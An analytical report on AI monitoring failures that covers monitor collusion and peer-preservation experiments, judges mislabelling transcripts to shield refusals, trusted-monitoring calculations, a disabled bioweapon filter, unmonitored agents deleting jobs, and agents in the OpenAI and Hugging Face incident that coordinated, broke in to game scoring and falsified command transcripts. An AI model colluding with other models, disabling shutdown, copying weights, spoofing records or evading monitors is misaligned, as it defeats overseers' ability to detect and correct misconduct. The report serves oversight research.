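Collusion may leave no trace except a missing flag, and most missing flags have other causes. The monitor may be unable to spot the problem, as when Anthropic's monitor caught only 32% of difficult cases buried in harmless text. It may also be unintentionally lenient, as models are when they rate their own earlier turn. The definition of misalignment in Anthropic's August report, as reproduced by thezvi, similarly excludes honest mistakes. It covers computation inside a model that a fully informed person would find unethical, even if nobody can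 observe it. Under this definition, two monitors could approve the same harmful transcript even though only one of them is misaligned.

Researchers can try to separate the causes by changing the conditions and checking whether the flag appears. The table shows the expected result when only one cause is present.

| Why the flag is missing | Show the action in a new conversation | Change what a flag will lead to |
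|---|---|---|
| The monitor can't spot the problem | Still missed | Still missed |
| It is lenient towards its own earlier turn | Flagged more often | Little change |
| It colludes | Probably still missed | Flagged more often if the new outcome suits it |

### Why copies of one model are a particular worry

In Tirole's model, the agent has to pay the supervisor to stay silent. A monitor that is a copy of the agent may stay silent without payment, because whatever made the agent treat its action as justified could persuade the monitor too.

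Anthropic wrote in April that models that rarely misbehave can supervise one another, provided their failures are independent. But a monitor that reads the whole session also reads whatever made the agent misbehave. If the same text affects both, the monitor is no use in the sessions where the agent misbehaves.

Copies can also coordinate without exchanging messages. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that 18 of 30 agents built on one model independently chose the same name for a code branch. It also describes a pricing game in which agents told to maximise their own profits agreed on minimum prices when they had a private channel. Without a direct channel, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public list. The game is weak evidence about monitors, because those agents all gained from high prices, whereas a monitor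 would not obviously gain from an agent's sabotage. Still, the game weakens one of Anthropic's reassurances, that a complicated plan could hardly spread between copies of Mythos Preview without a person or a monitor reading it, since staying silent about misconduct doesn't require a complicated plan.

Training the monitor and agent together could make collusion worse. If both earn more reward when the monitor raises fewer flags, the monitor may learn to ignore misconduct. When a model grades another model during training, a dishonest score can reward misconduct as well as hide it.

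### Anthropic's check in April 2026

Anthropic used Claude models extensively to grade and monitor Mythos Preview during its training and evaluation. The company considered whether those models might have systematically helped Mythos Preview hide a harmful goal, and concluded that this was unlikely.

For part of the evidence, researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts from reinforcement learning and from an automated test of the model's behaviour. They chose a substantial minority of the transcripts without using a model's scores, through methods such as random sampling and searching for specific text. Reading only the worst-scoring transcripts would have missed anything that a colluding grader had scored as harmless. The researchers found few important misses and no warning signs of deliberate tampering with scores.

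Reading on this scale can exclude only fairly common behaviour. If collusion appears in 1 of every 1,000 transcripts, the chance that 500 random transcripts include at least one case is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ = 39%

Anthropic doesn't report how many transcripts its researchers read. At the rate assumed earlier, 12 an hour, they would read 480 in 40 hours. If 200 of those were chosen at random, the chance would be 18%.

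A collusion rate of 1 in 1,000 transcripts can also be more serious than it seems, because a monitor can collude only when there is misconduct to hide. If 2% of transcripts contain misconduct, the monitor covers up one case in twenty. The 500 random transcripts would include only about ten with misconduct. Even if the monitor had correctly flagged all ten, researchers could rule out, with 95% confidence, only a collusion rate above 26% of misconduct cases.

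Anthropic also tested the behaviour directly in a few small investigations, in which a model acted as a monitor and had an opportunity to overlook bad behaviour by another instance of itself. Anthropic saw nothing concerning, but acknowledged that a model had written the scenarios, that they were probably not very realistic, and that the grading was largely automatic. The grader was Claude Opus 4.6, so Mythos Preview did not grade its own work, but any reason for leniency that the two Claude models shared could also have affected the grades.

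These checks covered training and evaluation. Anthropic also analysed some of the written reasoning of the offline monitors that read its staff's agent sessions, and judged that the monitors disclosed what they noticed. This is useful evidence against collusion if a monitor that hides misconduct would still mention it in its reasoning.

### Models that protect other models

Few public tests put two models together in this way. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* found almost no multi-agent evaluations in system cards, the reports that companies publish about new models. The best-known experiments come from outside the companies. Potter and colleagues (2026) studied *peer-preservation*, their term for one model resisting the shutdown of another.

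Researchers gave a model, the critic, an ordinary task that would get another AI agent, its peer, shut down if the critic did it honestly. The study used eight models and six scenarios. In one scenario, the critic scored 20 of the peer's answers, which the researchers had written to fail, and a low total meant the peer would be retired. In another, the critic had access to a settings file where it could turn off the shutdown mechanism. In a third, the critic had to delete files from a server that held the peer's weights (the numbers that make up a model) and could secretly copy the weights elsewhere.

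The researchers also varied how well the critic and its peer had worked together, with trust scores of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10. Dawn Song, who led the research, told Fortune (*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, 2026) that the prompt never mentioned protecting the peer. The critic learned of the relationship from documents it read during the task. Some critics inflated the peer's scores, disabled its shutdown or moved its weights, and did so more often when the two had worked well together.

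*Peer Preservation in LLMs* reports a replication with five of the models, using 50 runs per condition according to its text or 100 according to its appendix. In most scenarios the effect went in the same direction as in the original study, but its size was less consistent. Rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the originals, while Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. The original team also got different results when it reran Gemini 3 Flash with the same set-up, possibly because Google had altered the model. A company that tests its monitor only once may therefore learn little about how the monitor behaves months later.

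The replication team then replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. Across four models, the critics protected people about as much as they protected AI agents. Potter's team had suggested two motives, either "a general aversion to causing perceived harm to other agents" or something like AI solidarity (Fortune, 2026). The result with human employees favours the general aversion. It also suggests that hiding that the agent is an AI wouldn't make a monitor more honest, though hiding what will happen to the agent might.

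The protection counts as collusion only if it is deliberate. In 99% of Kimi K2.5's misaligned runs, the written reasoning contained both an acknowledgement of a conflict with the instructions and a justification for acting anyway. An AI model, GPT-4.1-mini, classified the reasoning and also scored the transcripts for inflated grades. The replicators checked only 50 of its scores by hand. The results on disabling shutdown and copying weights are more reliable, because a program could count those actions from the tools the critic used.

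A test that looks for only one form of protection can also mislead. In OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, the rate of copying weights fell from 9.1% to 2.8% over three stages of training. But the rate of behaving honestly only when watched rose from 0.7% to 5.0%, and the total across four kinds of misconduct barely changed.

These critics were grading a peer's performance, which is a different task from checking a transcript for sabotage. Some models, especially Claude Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, also openly refused the task because they considered the shutdown unethical. Open refusal is inconvenient, but it alerts people to something that needs their attention.

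### Judges that recognised the right label

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a test closer to a monitor's job. Models judged 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction on ethical grounds. Some instructions involved causing distress to AI systems, and others political surveillance. The judge had to label each transcript as compliant or non-compliant with the operator's instructions. Since the agent had refused, the correct label was always "non-compliant".

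The researchers kept the transcripts the same and changed what the prompt said about how the label would be used. In the standard version, non-compliant transcripts would serve as negative examples in training, so an honest label would discourage future models from refusing. A second version reversed this, and a third left out how the label would be used. The table shows how often Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 90 attempts at each version.

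| What the prompt told the judge | Wrong label |
|---|---|
| An honest label will discourage such refusals | 86% |
| Nothing about how training will use the label | 28% |
| The wrong label will discourage such refusals | 17% |
| As in the first row, with a stricter definition of compliance | 7% |
| As in the first row, with an option to decline | 4% |

Inability can't explain a fall from 86% to 17% on identical transcripts. In one run, the judge acknowledged in its reasoning that the literal answer was "non-compliant", then gave the other label to protect the behaviour. Claude Opus 4.8's answers changed even more, from 74% wrong to 3%.

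The stricter definition and the option to decline didn't make Mythos Preview a reliable judge. With the stricter definition, 76% of its replies contained no valid label, mostly because it refused to give one. When offered an option to decline instead, Claude judges mostly took it, and none gave the correct label. Some still gave the wrong label, including Sonnet 4.6 in 27% of attempts. A monitoring system could send every refusal to a person for review, but it would miss those cases if it treated a missing verdict as a pass.

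The agents in these transcripts had refused to do something objectionable, so protecting them is very different from covering up sabotage. The researchers had also picked refusals that Claude models were likely to approve of. Judges from other companies were wrong in only 1% to 14% of attempts at the standard version, but Lynch and colleagues hadn't searched as hard for behaviour those models were likely to protect. The finding still bears on Anthropic's April check because Opus 4.6, which graded its tests of whether a monitor would overlook misconduct, gave the wrong label in 62% of attempts here.

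A longer test, in which models audited another model and then wrote a report ending in a label, had similar results. When an honest label would train away the audited model's refusal, Opus 4.6 gave the wrong label in all ten runs, Sonnet 4.6 in seven and GPT-5.4 in none. When the consequence was reversed, none of the 30 labels was wrong. One Opus 4.6 report described the agent's refusal accurately and then labelled it compliant. A person reading the report could have caught the contradiction, but software that collected only the labels would have missed it.

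In 11 of 20 runs of a separate simulation, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged a research project it objected to. Lynch and colleagues warn that a judge with the same objection might not report such an agent, but they didn't test the judge and agent together.

### A strong monitor or a trusted one

Developers can use a weaker monitor that is less likely to collude, and that they trust because it seems incapable of scheming without getting caught. Research on this approach, called *trusted monitoring*, has generally found that a weaker model can catch a useful share of a stronger agent's misconduct, though it misses some that a stronger monitor would catch.

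Suppose a strong monitor catches 95% of harmful actions when it is honest, and a trusted one catches 70%. If the strong monitor colludes with probability *c*, its average recall is 0.95 × (1 − *c*). The trusted monitor is better when

0.95 × (1 − *c*) < 0.70

which means *c* > 1 − 0.70 / 0.95, or about 26%. The closer the two are in ability, the less suspicion it takes to prefer the trusted one. If it caught 90%, the threshold would be only 5%.

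The 26% applies to a single harmful action. If the agent acts several times, the chance of catching it depends on whether the monitor's behavior varies independently between actions or stays the same. Suppose there is a probability *c* that the strong monitor always colludes with this agent. Suppose also that both monitors' ordinary misses are independent, and that catching one action is enough.

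| Harmful actions | Trusted monitor catches at least one | Honest strong monitor catches at least one | Trusted monitor is better if *c* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 95% | 26% |
| 2 | 91% | 99.8% | 9% |
| 3 | 97% | 99.99% | 3% |
| 5 | 99.8% | almost 100% | 0.2% |

An honest but mediocre monitor has another chance to catch an attack with each action, while a monitor that always colludes never catches anything. The honest monitor loses this advantage if it keeps missing the same kind of attack, and the threshold then stays near 26% or rises slightly.

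Estimating *c*, the chance that the monitor colludes on each case, is the hard part. If the monitor reported everything in ten tests, that would rule out a *c* of 26% with 95% confidence. But a monitor that recognises the tests might report honestly in all ten and collude afterwards. Lynch and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal signs of recognising a test. The model's rate of blackmail in a simulated scenario rose from 0% to about 7%.

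A company can also run both monitors and review flags from either, though this produces more false alarms. If their misses are independent, the two would catch 98.5% of harmful actions if the strong monitor never colluded with the agent, and 70% if it always did.

In April, Anthropic settled on a compromise and had Opus 4.6, a capable but older model, monitor Mythos Preview. It argued that models up to the level of Opus 4.6 couldn't reliably hide a harmful goal across heavy use. An outside test gave this choice some further support. When taking over a research project that already contained small acts of sabotage, an early version of Mythos Preview was more than twice as likely as Opus 4.6 to continue them.

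thezvi points out that much of the evidence about hidden abilities comes from evaluations, which a model with such abilities might recognise. Anthropic's own confidence has also fallen. With the release of Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low instead of very low, citing incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Nor does being weaker make a model honest, as the wrong labels from Opus 4.6 show. Its motive was at least visible in some of its written reasoning.

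### Which human safeguards carry over

In *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) identify five kinds of method that governments and companies have long used to prevent collusion between people: punishment, rewards for confessing or informing, monitoring and audits, market design, and governance. They propose an AI version of each but don't test them, and most of their examples involve agents colluding with each other.

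Punishment is harder to use against collusion by AI monitors than by companies. In 2016 the European Commission fined truck makers €2.93 billion for running a cartel, and other firms could take that as a warning. In a simulation that Idowu and colleagues cite, a penalty for high prices nearly eliminated collusion between pricing programs, because the programs kept learning from their results. A deployed monitor usually doesn't learn from one session to the next, so a penalty can affect it only through further training, which might teach it to hide collusion better. It can also be unclear what to punish, since a developer can slightly alter a model and release it under a new name.

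Rewards for informing have similar problems. One truck maker, MAN, avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing the cartel. A developer could likewise reward a monitor in training for each violation it reports, but the monitor might then invent violations, so someone would have to check every report. Idowu and colleagues add that agents could take turns colluding and informing to collect the rewards. A model might also collude from habits learned in training, without anything inside it that corresponds to knowing about the collusion, and it would then have nothing to report.

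Measures used on human inspectors carry over better to AI monitors when they don't depend on the monitor's motives. People can audit a random sample of what the monitor passed, and a company can deny the team that builds the agents access to the monitor's settings. Regulators also rotate their inspectors. A company would have to rotate between different models, because copies of the same model have the same dispositions. A model from another developer may make many of the same mistakes as the agent, but it could be less likely to protect the agent.

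Withholding information can also help. Mythos Preview gave far fewer wrong labels when the prompt didn't mention how training would use them. But it still recognized it was working in a training pipeline, and a monitor may infer what its flags are for. Removing too much context would also make unintentional mistakes more likely, as with Claude Code's classifier.

An AI monitor is in one respect easier to investigate than a human auditor, because it can review the same case repeatedly with no memory of earlier reviews and different information about what a flag will lead to. A company could rerun transcripts that the monitor passed, change the stated consequence of a flag, and have people read the transcripts where the verdict changed. This test would miss a monitor that treated the new consequence as false, or one that would protect the agent whatever the consequence was.

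## The safety filter that was off for eleven months

A monitor that isn't running misses all misconduct, not just the misconduct that a colluding monitor would hide. Anthropic disclosed in its August *Risk Report* that, from May 2025 to April 2026, its blocking filter for biological weapons did not cover any of the conversations that outside contractors had with its models. The filter is meant to stop people misusing a model, while the monitors described so far supervise agents, but someone could disconnect an agent monitor by mistake in much the same way.

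### One setting for the filter and its records

The contractors worked on Anthropic's human feedback platforms, where people talk to a model and rate its answers to help train it. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Nearly all of these people could hold open-ended conversations with the models.

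The cause was a setting meant only for internal use, which turned off both the blocking and the record of anything the filter flagged. Reviewers therefore received no flags from these platforms, just as they would have if the filter had been working and nobody had asked about weapons. If the setting had turned off only the blocking, flags would have kept arriving, and someone would probably have asked why the requests had gone through.

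Anthropic deliberately exempts some people from its filters. Anthropic (2023) set out its safety commitments in a Responsible Scaling Policy, and a plan it added in October 2024 relied on vetting users to compensate for any loosened filter. In May 2025 Anthropic wrote that it vetted exempted users manually. The contractors got the exemption although only the vendors that hired them had vetted them. Anthropic now thinks someone seeking a weapon could probably have got a job at one of those vendors. Its February risk report had not considered the platforms as a source of risk.

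Anthropic learned of another failure on the same platforms from an outside tip. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to reach models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, which ran without the blocking biological filter for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of the tip, but the flaw had been exploitable for several weeks.

### What the later review can establish

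Anthropic still had the raw transcripts, so it could search them for what the filter should have caught. Claude Sonnet 5 checked every message that people had sent during the eleven months and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk. This kind of search works only if the records are accurate, and some records in the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident were not.

| Source of the flagged transcripts | Flagged | Read by staff in the review |
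|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 | None reported |
| Red-teaming, in which people deliberately seek harmful answers | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everyone else | 62 | 62 |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of the conversations covered knowledge with both harmless and harmful uses.

These readings can't show how many harmful conversations Sonnet 5 passed, and The Next Web mentions no random sample of the unflagged ones. A sample of practical size wouldn't have helped much. By the 3/*n* rule, finding no harmful exchanges in a sample of 3,000 would rule out a rate above 1 in 1,000, but there could still be as many as 133,000 harmful exchanges overall.

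Having a model read everything can give a much tighter limit, provided that its recall is known. Suppose *k* people made a real attempt to get help with a weapon, Sonnet 5 had a recall of *r*, and its misses were independent. The chance that it missed all of them is

(1 − *r*)ᵏ

If Sonnet 5 has a recall of 50%, the chance that it would miss all of five attempts is 3%. So if staff would have recognised any attempt it flagged, finding none rules out five or more attempts with 95% confidence. With a recall of 20%, finding none rules out only 14 or more.

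Anthropic may already have the data to estimate that recall. The red-teamers were trying to get harmful answers, so their conversations amount to planted tests. Sonnet 5 flagged 378 of them. If Anthropic knows how many red-team conversations sought harmful biological content, it can work out what share Sonnet 5 caught. Recall might be lower for someone who spread their questions over many conversations. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* justifies keeping customers' data for 30 days on similar grounds, since single requests made while developing a bioweapon may look harmless.

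Setting aside most of the red-team transcripts was also risky, because Anthropic thinks someone with bad intentions could have used a red-teaming job to gain access. Their requests would look like their colleagues'. Even if all 30 transcripts in the sample were innocent, as many as 34 of the 378 could have been real attempts.

Anthropic concludes that the outage is very unlikely to have increased the real-world risk, partly because the conversations were mostly short and a weapon would take sustained help. The blogger thezvi is less sure that short conversations are safe, since someone stuck on one step might need only one good answer. He agrees with Anthropic's main worry, that there are probably other failures of this kind that nobody has found.

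### When no flags should raise an alarm

Sonnet 5's 1,197 flagged transcripts work out at about 3.6 a day. If flags arrive independently at a steady rate of *λ* a day, the chance of seeing none in *t* days is

*e* to the power of (−*λ* × *t*)

At 3.6 flags a day, the chance of two days in a row without any is 0.07%. A single day without flags would happen by chance about once every five weeks. An alarm triggered by two days without flags would go off falsely about once in four years.

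Real flags arrive less regularly than this. About 95% of the flagged transcripts came from Anthropic's own teams or from red-teaming, and both probably slow down at weekends and between projects. The filter that should have been running was also a different model from Sonnet 5 and might have flagged more or fewer conversations. The table shows how long a silence would have to last, under different assumptions, before its probability fell below 1 in 1,000.

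| Assumption | Flags a day | Days of silence |
|---|---|---|
| The filter flags as much as Sonnet 5 | 3.6 | 2 |
| The filter flags a tenth as much | 0.36 | 20 |
| Only the 62 other transcripts count | 0.19 | 38 |

Even the slowest of these alarms would have gone off within six weeks.

But an alarm triggered by a sudden drop in flags would have missed the outage, because the count on these platforms was zero from the start. Anthropic would have needed an expected rate from another source, such as similar traffic where the filter was working. It would also have needed a separate count for each platform, since flags from other traffic would have kept a company-wide total above zero. Keeping separate counts requires a list of the platforms where flags should appear.

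Partial failures take longer to detect. At a steady 3.6 flags a day, seeing 18 flags or fewer in ten days, when 36 is usual, is about as unlikely as seeing none for two days. Even then, people may be making fewer harmful requests.

### Testing the filter on purpose

A safety filter that raises no flags may have found nothing harmful, or it may be off. A company can check by sending a known harmful request through every platform each day and confirming that the filter blocks it and that the flag reaches a reviewer.

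If a working filter catches 95% of these requests, it would miss three in a row only about once in 8,000 times, so three days of tests would have exposed the outage. This calculation doesn't depend on how often real users ask about weapons.

The test request has to take the same route as real traffic. A tester with an ordinary customer account would have seen the filter working normally, because the wrong setting applied only to the feedback platforms. The request would have had to come from a contractor's account. The tester would also have had to check that the request was flagged, since a filter can block a request without recording it.

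thezvi wants a loud alarm whenever a monitor is off. That would help when someone disables a working monitor, but it might not help with a platform that nobody ever connected.

An obvious test request shows that the filter is running but reveals little about its recall on subtle attacks, just as pressing the button on a smoke alarm doesn't test whether smoke from a slow fire in another room will reach the sensor. One crude example a day is enough to detect an outage, but measuring recall takes many realistic examples.

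### The agent that nobody was monitoring

Daily tests can cover only the systems that a company knows about. In the incident mentioned earlier, in which an agent deleted a large number of computing jobs, Anthropic was neither logging nor monitoring one employee's AI use. That employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Following old instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks turned off. These agents were also unmonitored, and one of them deleted the jobs.

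Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but can't confirm this because it has no monitoring record to check, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. For the filter outage, it could at least go back to the transcripts. A company that can't monitor everything can still gain a lot by keeping records to review later.

One way to find such agents without waiting for damage is to compare the number of requests that the company's models answered with the number that its monitors could have sampled. Any difference is activity outside the monitoring. A gap matters more when agents can start other agents, because it can then spread to many of them. Anthropic now has blocking controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping their permission checks. But in August its offline monitoring still did not cover all employees or all activity on its most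 sensitive clusters.

### Incidents on lightly sampled traffic

A monitor can read almost none of the activity it covers. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* states that the cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise its misalignment rating occurred in traffic sampled at 0.2%. At that rate, as calculated earlier, the monitor has an 18% chance of reading at least one action in a session of 100, and an 86% chance in a session of 1,000. But if a harmful action occurs in the longer session with only 100 actions left, including itself, the chance that the monitor reads that action or a later one is still 18%.

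The true chance may have been lower, because the incidents happened in evaluations run by other organisations, and Anthropic named such evaluations as the main gap in its monitoring. Anthropic (2026) describes four incidents at one of these organisations in which the models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository, and 15 systems installed it.

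Anthropic did not find these incidents through routine monitoring. A letter from US Rep. Casar's office (2026) says that Anthropic began reviewing its evaluation transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The earliest incident known at that point had gone unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic then found one from January that had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

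More sampling might not have been enough. When Anthropic later tested its new offline monitors on the incidents, they caught all but the one involving Mythos 5. They missed that one because they read the agent's reasoning and concluded from it that the internet was simulated. The classifier from Claude Code's auto mode, which doesn't read the agent's reasoning, would have blocked two of the three main incidents. New blocking monitors reliably caught this kind of behaviour, but Anthropic had built them in response to the incidents, so this is weak evidence that they would catch different behaviour.

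Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts also provided a small test of recall. A first scan looked for signs of internet access and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for review. The search found all four known incidents again and nothing else as severe. This is reassuring, but finding four out of four is compatible with a recall as low as 40%, and all four involved the same evaluation partner and the same kind of mistake.

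### Wider coverage since August

At the end of August, Anthropic announced a real-time monitor for its evaluations. If a model aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape or unexpectedly gets internet access, the monitor blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic put a similar monitor into its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments. It also extended offline monitoring to most other internal agent use and began building controls to prevent employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards.

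Organisations that test unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards now have to confirm that the test environment is isolated before every evaluation. As a planted test of the environment, they also have a model try to escape under close supervision. During the evaluation, their monitors should follow network activity as well as the model's reasoning and actions. A network record could show a real internet connection even if the model's reasoning has led the monitor to treat everything as simulated.

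Wider coverage produces more flags for people to judge. At Anthropic, automated monitors flagged faulty training environments, but human reviewers sometimes dismissed the correct flags as false positives, and the environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed more cases, some involving US government websites. For example, Claude had submitted a sensitive form on a real website and had used link-shortening services to get around limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than the earlier incidents. Shortening a link is ordinary, so a monitor that read every action might still approve it unless it had information about the limits the agent was trying to avoid.

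## Falsified records in the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

A monitor that covers every agent can still fail if the agents can change what it reads. Some OpenAI agents did this during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, though the only known cases were small experiments. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone, but about 1,200 of them communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. According to OpenAI, they ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

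The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. It attributes about 95% of the agents to an internal research model and the rest to the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, so they looked for ways to cheat. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the evaluation would score them.

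### Warnings that reached people

OpenAI has monitors that read its agents' written reasoning, but they did not run on these evaluations. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the monitors covered many training runs and most internal coding. Evaluations were the main gap in Anthropic's monitoring too.

People at OpenAI still had several warnings, mostly from ordinary security tools.

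| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet | The leaders who handled July's response did not grasp its significance |
| 27 June | A security tool detected agents scanning the internal network | Staff traced this to the evaluation and let it continue |
| 5 July | Staff found that agents had taken over a shared software service | OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed evaluations on 7 July |
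| 19 July | A security tool detected unusual activity involving the service's credentials | OpenAI began stopping the evaluation |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The June alert was correct, and the staff who investigated it also found an earlier message board. A more accurate monitor would not have helped, because the failure came after the alert had reached a person.

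OpenAI did not detect the attack on Hugging Face while it was under way, from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI got in touch the next day as a customer whose data might be affected. OpenAI did not find Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored until after the alert on 19 July. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them and had found the address of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. The two companies needed each other's records to work out that they were investigating the same incident.

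OpenAI writes that its current reasoning monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. But it had improved its monitoring for this kind of behaviour with hindsight, so the claim is only weak evidence of how the monitors would handle an unfamiliar attack. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. How well this rule works will depend largely on what staff count as false, since the staff in June knew what the agents were doing and still let them continue.

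A search of the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered telling a person about the misconduct, and none that tried.

### Commands that never ran

In one transcript, an agent appears to run a command that prints "REAL" and then waits. The recorded result is "SPOOFTEST", and it came back immediately, because a hidden command had run instead. By the end, agents could make the transcript show one command while the computer ran another.

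The agents wanted this ability because they believed a scoring program would read their transcripts to check how they had solved the task. OpenAI's scorer did not check this. Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak signs that agents wanted to hide anything from people. The agents also did not alter their written reasoning, and they discussed the falsification openly in it.

A monitor that read this reasoning would therefore have had a good chance of detecting the falsification. A blocking monitor that reads only commands, as Claude Code's classifier mostly does, could approve a harmless command and be unable to detect that something else ran in its place. The preparations for a falsified command were in the transcript, so a monitor that read the session from the beginning might have caught them, but one that read only a later part might not have.

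Agents also tried to remove evidence afterwards. They edited log files they could reach, but this had no effect on the transcripts, which OpenAI recorded separately. Wijk and colleagues found no successful edits of this kind up to 13 July, but they can't rule them out, especially after that date, when agents gained control of more of OpenAI's systems.

OpenAI's report seems to contradict part of this. It states that no attempt OpenAI observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see, but Wijk and colleagues found false results in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. Perhaps the graders and monitors read a different record. OpenAI may also mean that nobody altered a log after it was written, but a secure log can still contain a result that the agent falsified before the system recorded it. The two reports came out on the same day, and neither addresses the discrepancy.

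### What the 7% measures

Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence of falsified commands or results in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or roughly 7%. Nearly 1,200 of the transcripts came from a search for agents that had used the main message board, and the rest came from an earlier set that OpenAI assembled by searching for signs of the intrusion, so the sample was not random.

The 7% therefore applies only to agents involved with the board. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments. If there were 20,000, and none outside the 1,300 falsified anything, the overall rate would be about 0.5%. The investigators did not examine the other agents' transcripts. Those agents probably falsified records at a lower rate, since agents learned the technique from the board.

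Even for the board's users, 7% is a minimum, because the search for falsified records missed some cases that the investigators knew about, including one involving the agent that had started the board. Sampling error hardly matters, since the set includes nearly all of the users. If the search found only half the cases, the true share would be about 15%.

All the falsifications the search found were small tests and easy to recognise. More skilful ones would be harder to find, so their absence from the 96 is weak evidence that there were none. Wijk and colleagues reply that if agents had produced skilful falsifications, they would have expected to see some of intermediate skill too. This is reasonable, but it depends on the same search being able to find the intermediate cases.

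### When every reader has the same record

Suppose a monitor, a human reviewer and an outside investigator each catch 90% of harmful actions when the record is accurate, and their mistakes are independent. Together they miss only 0.1%. Now suppose agents conceal 5% of their harmful actions by falsifying the record. All three readers miss those, and the total becomes

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 = 5.1%

or about 50 times as many. A fourth reader would bring it down only to 5.0%.

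Most methods for finding a monitor's misses also fail when transcripts are falsified. A person who reads a random sample will see harmless commands where harmful ones ran. Planted transcripts won't reveal the falsification if the harmful action is visible in them. Outside reports can still expose it, because Hugging Face's records did not depend on what OpenAI's transcripts contained.

The remedy is to record what the computer actually does using systems outside the agent's control. For example, the machine that hosts an agent's isolated workspace can log the programs that run, and separate network equipment can log the connections they make. The agent might take over the host as well, so the network log should be on a system that the host's credentials can't unlock. The company can then compare the logs with the transcript. If a logged connection doesn't match anything in the transcript,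 the transcript is false or incomplete. OpenAI plans to add more sensors on host machines and overlapping network controls, on the assumption that agents may attack the controls themselves.

Wijk and colleagues made this kind of comparison using the message board. They picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one in the roughly 285 transcripts OpenAI had initially given them. They could trace only three of the 15 sampled messages about Hugging Face to an agent in that set. OpenAI repeated the exercise with about 300 such messages and traced 25%. The investigators could therefore show, without seeing the missing transcripts, that they had been given only a minority of the relevant activity.

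OpenAI then provided the larger set. In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators traced 99 to an agent in the set and 93 to the exact action. They conclude that these agents produced well over 95% of the board's activity. The sample alone supports a slightly weaker claim, because the 95% confidence interval for 99 out of 100 starts at 94.6%.

Most of the seven messages without a matching action had ordinary explanations, such as a transcript that ended early or lost some activity when the agent's workspace was reset. If the same 7% rate held across the board's roughly 63,000 messages, not counting files, about 4,400 would have no matching action. A few deliberate gaps would be very hard to spot among so many accidental ones. A company would have to fix the ordinary faults in its records before a mismatch could serve as a useful alarm.

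The board was also an imperfect second source, because the agents wrote it. By the time OpenAI copied it on 20 July, agents had gained administrator access to the system that held it. Wijk and colleagues saw only failed attempts to delete or edit messages, and think it unlikely that agents changed the board much.

### Reliance on an OpenAI model

The investigators could not read the transcripts in full because many ran to millions of tokens. If the average was five million, the set contained 6.5 billion tokens, which would take one person about 175 to 225 years to read at the speed Pistillo and colleagues assumed. So GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading, often with one agent directing many others. Wijk and colleagues estimate that this used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free.

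GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. The investigators did not catch it lying, but they are not confident that they would have. They also worried that reading transcripts full of agents helping one another might encourage it to collude.

The investigators did find many ordinary errors. The analysis model left a large amount of data out of an early chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. It often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. For example, when an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to a private Hugging Face repository with an innocent-sounding description, the model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked for a second review, another analysis agent suggested that the first had made the behaviour sound too concerning.

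To check the work, the investigators read many board messages and parts of many transcripts, adjusted their instructions when they noticed errors, and spot-checked the analysis. They also had to estimate when each action took place. They compared 20 of these estimates with exact times from OpenAI and found them accurate to within a few minutes, though this check relied on OpenAI's own data.

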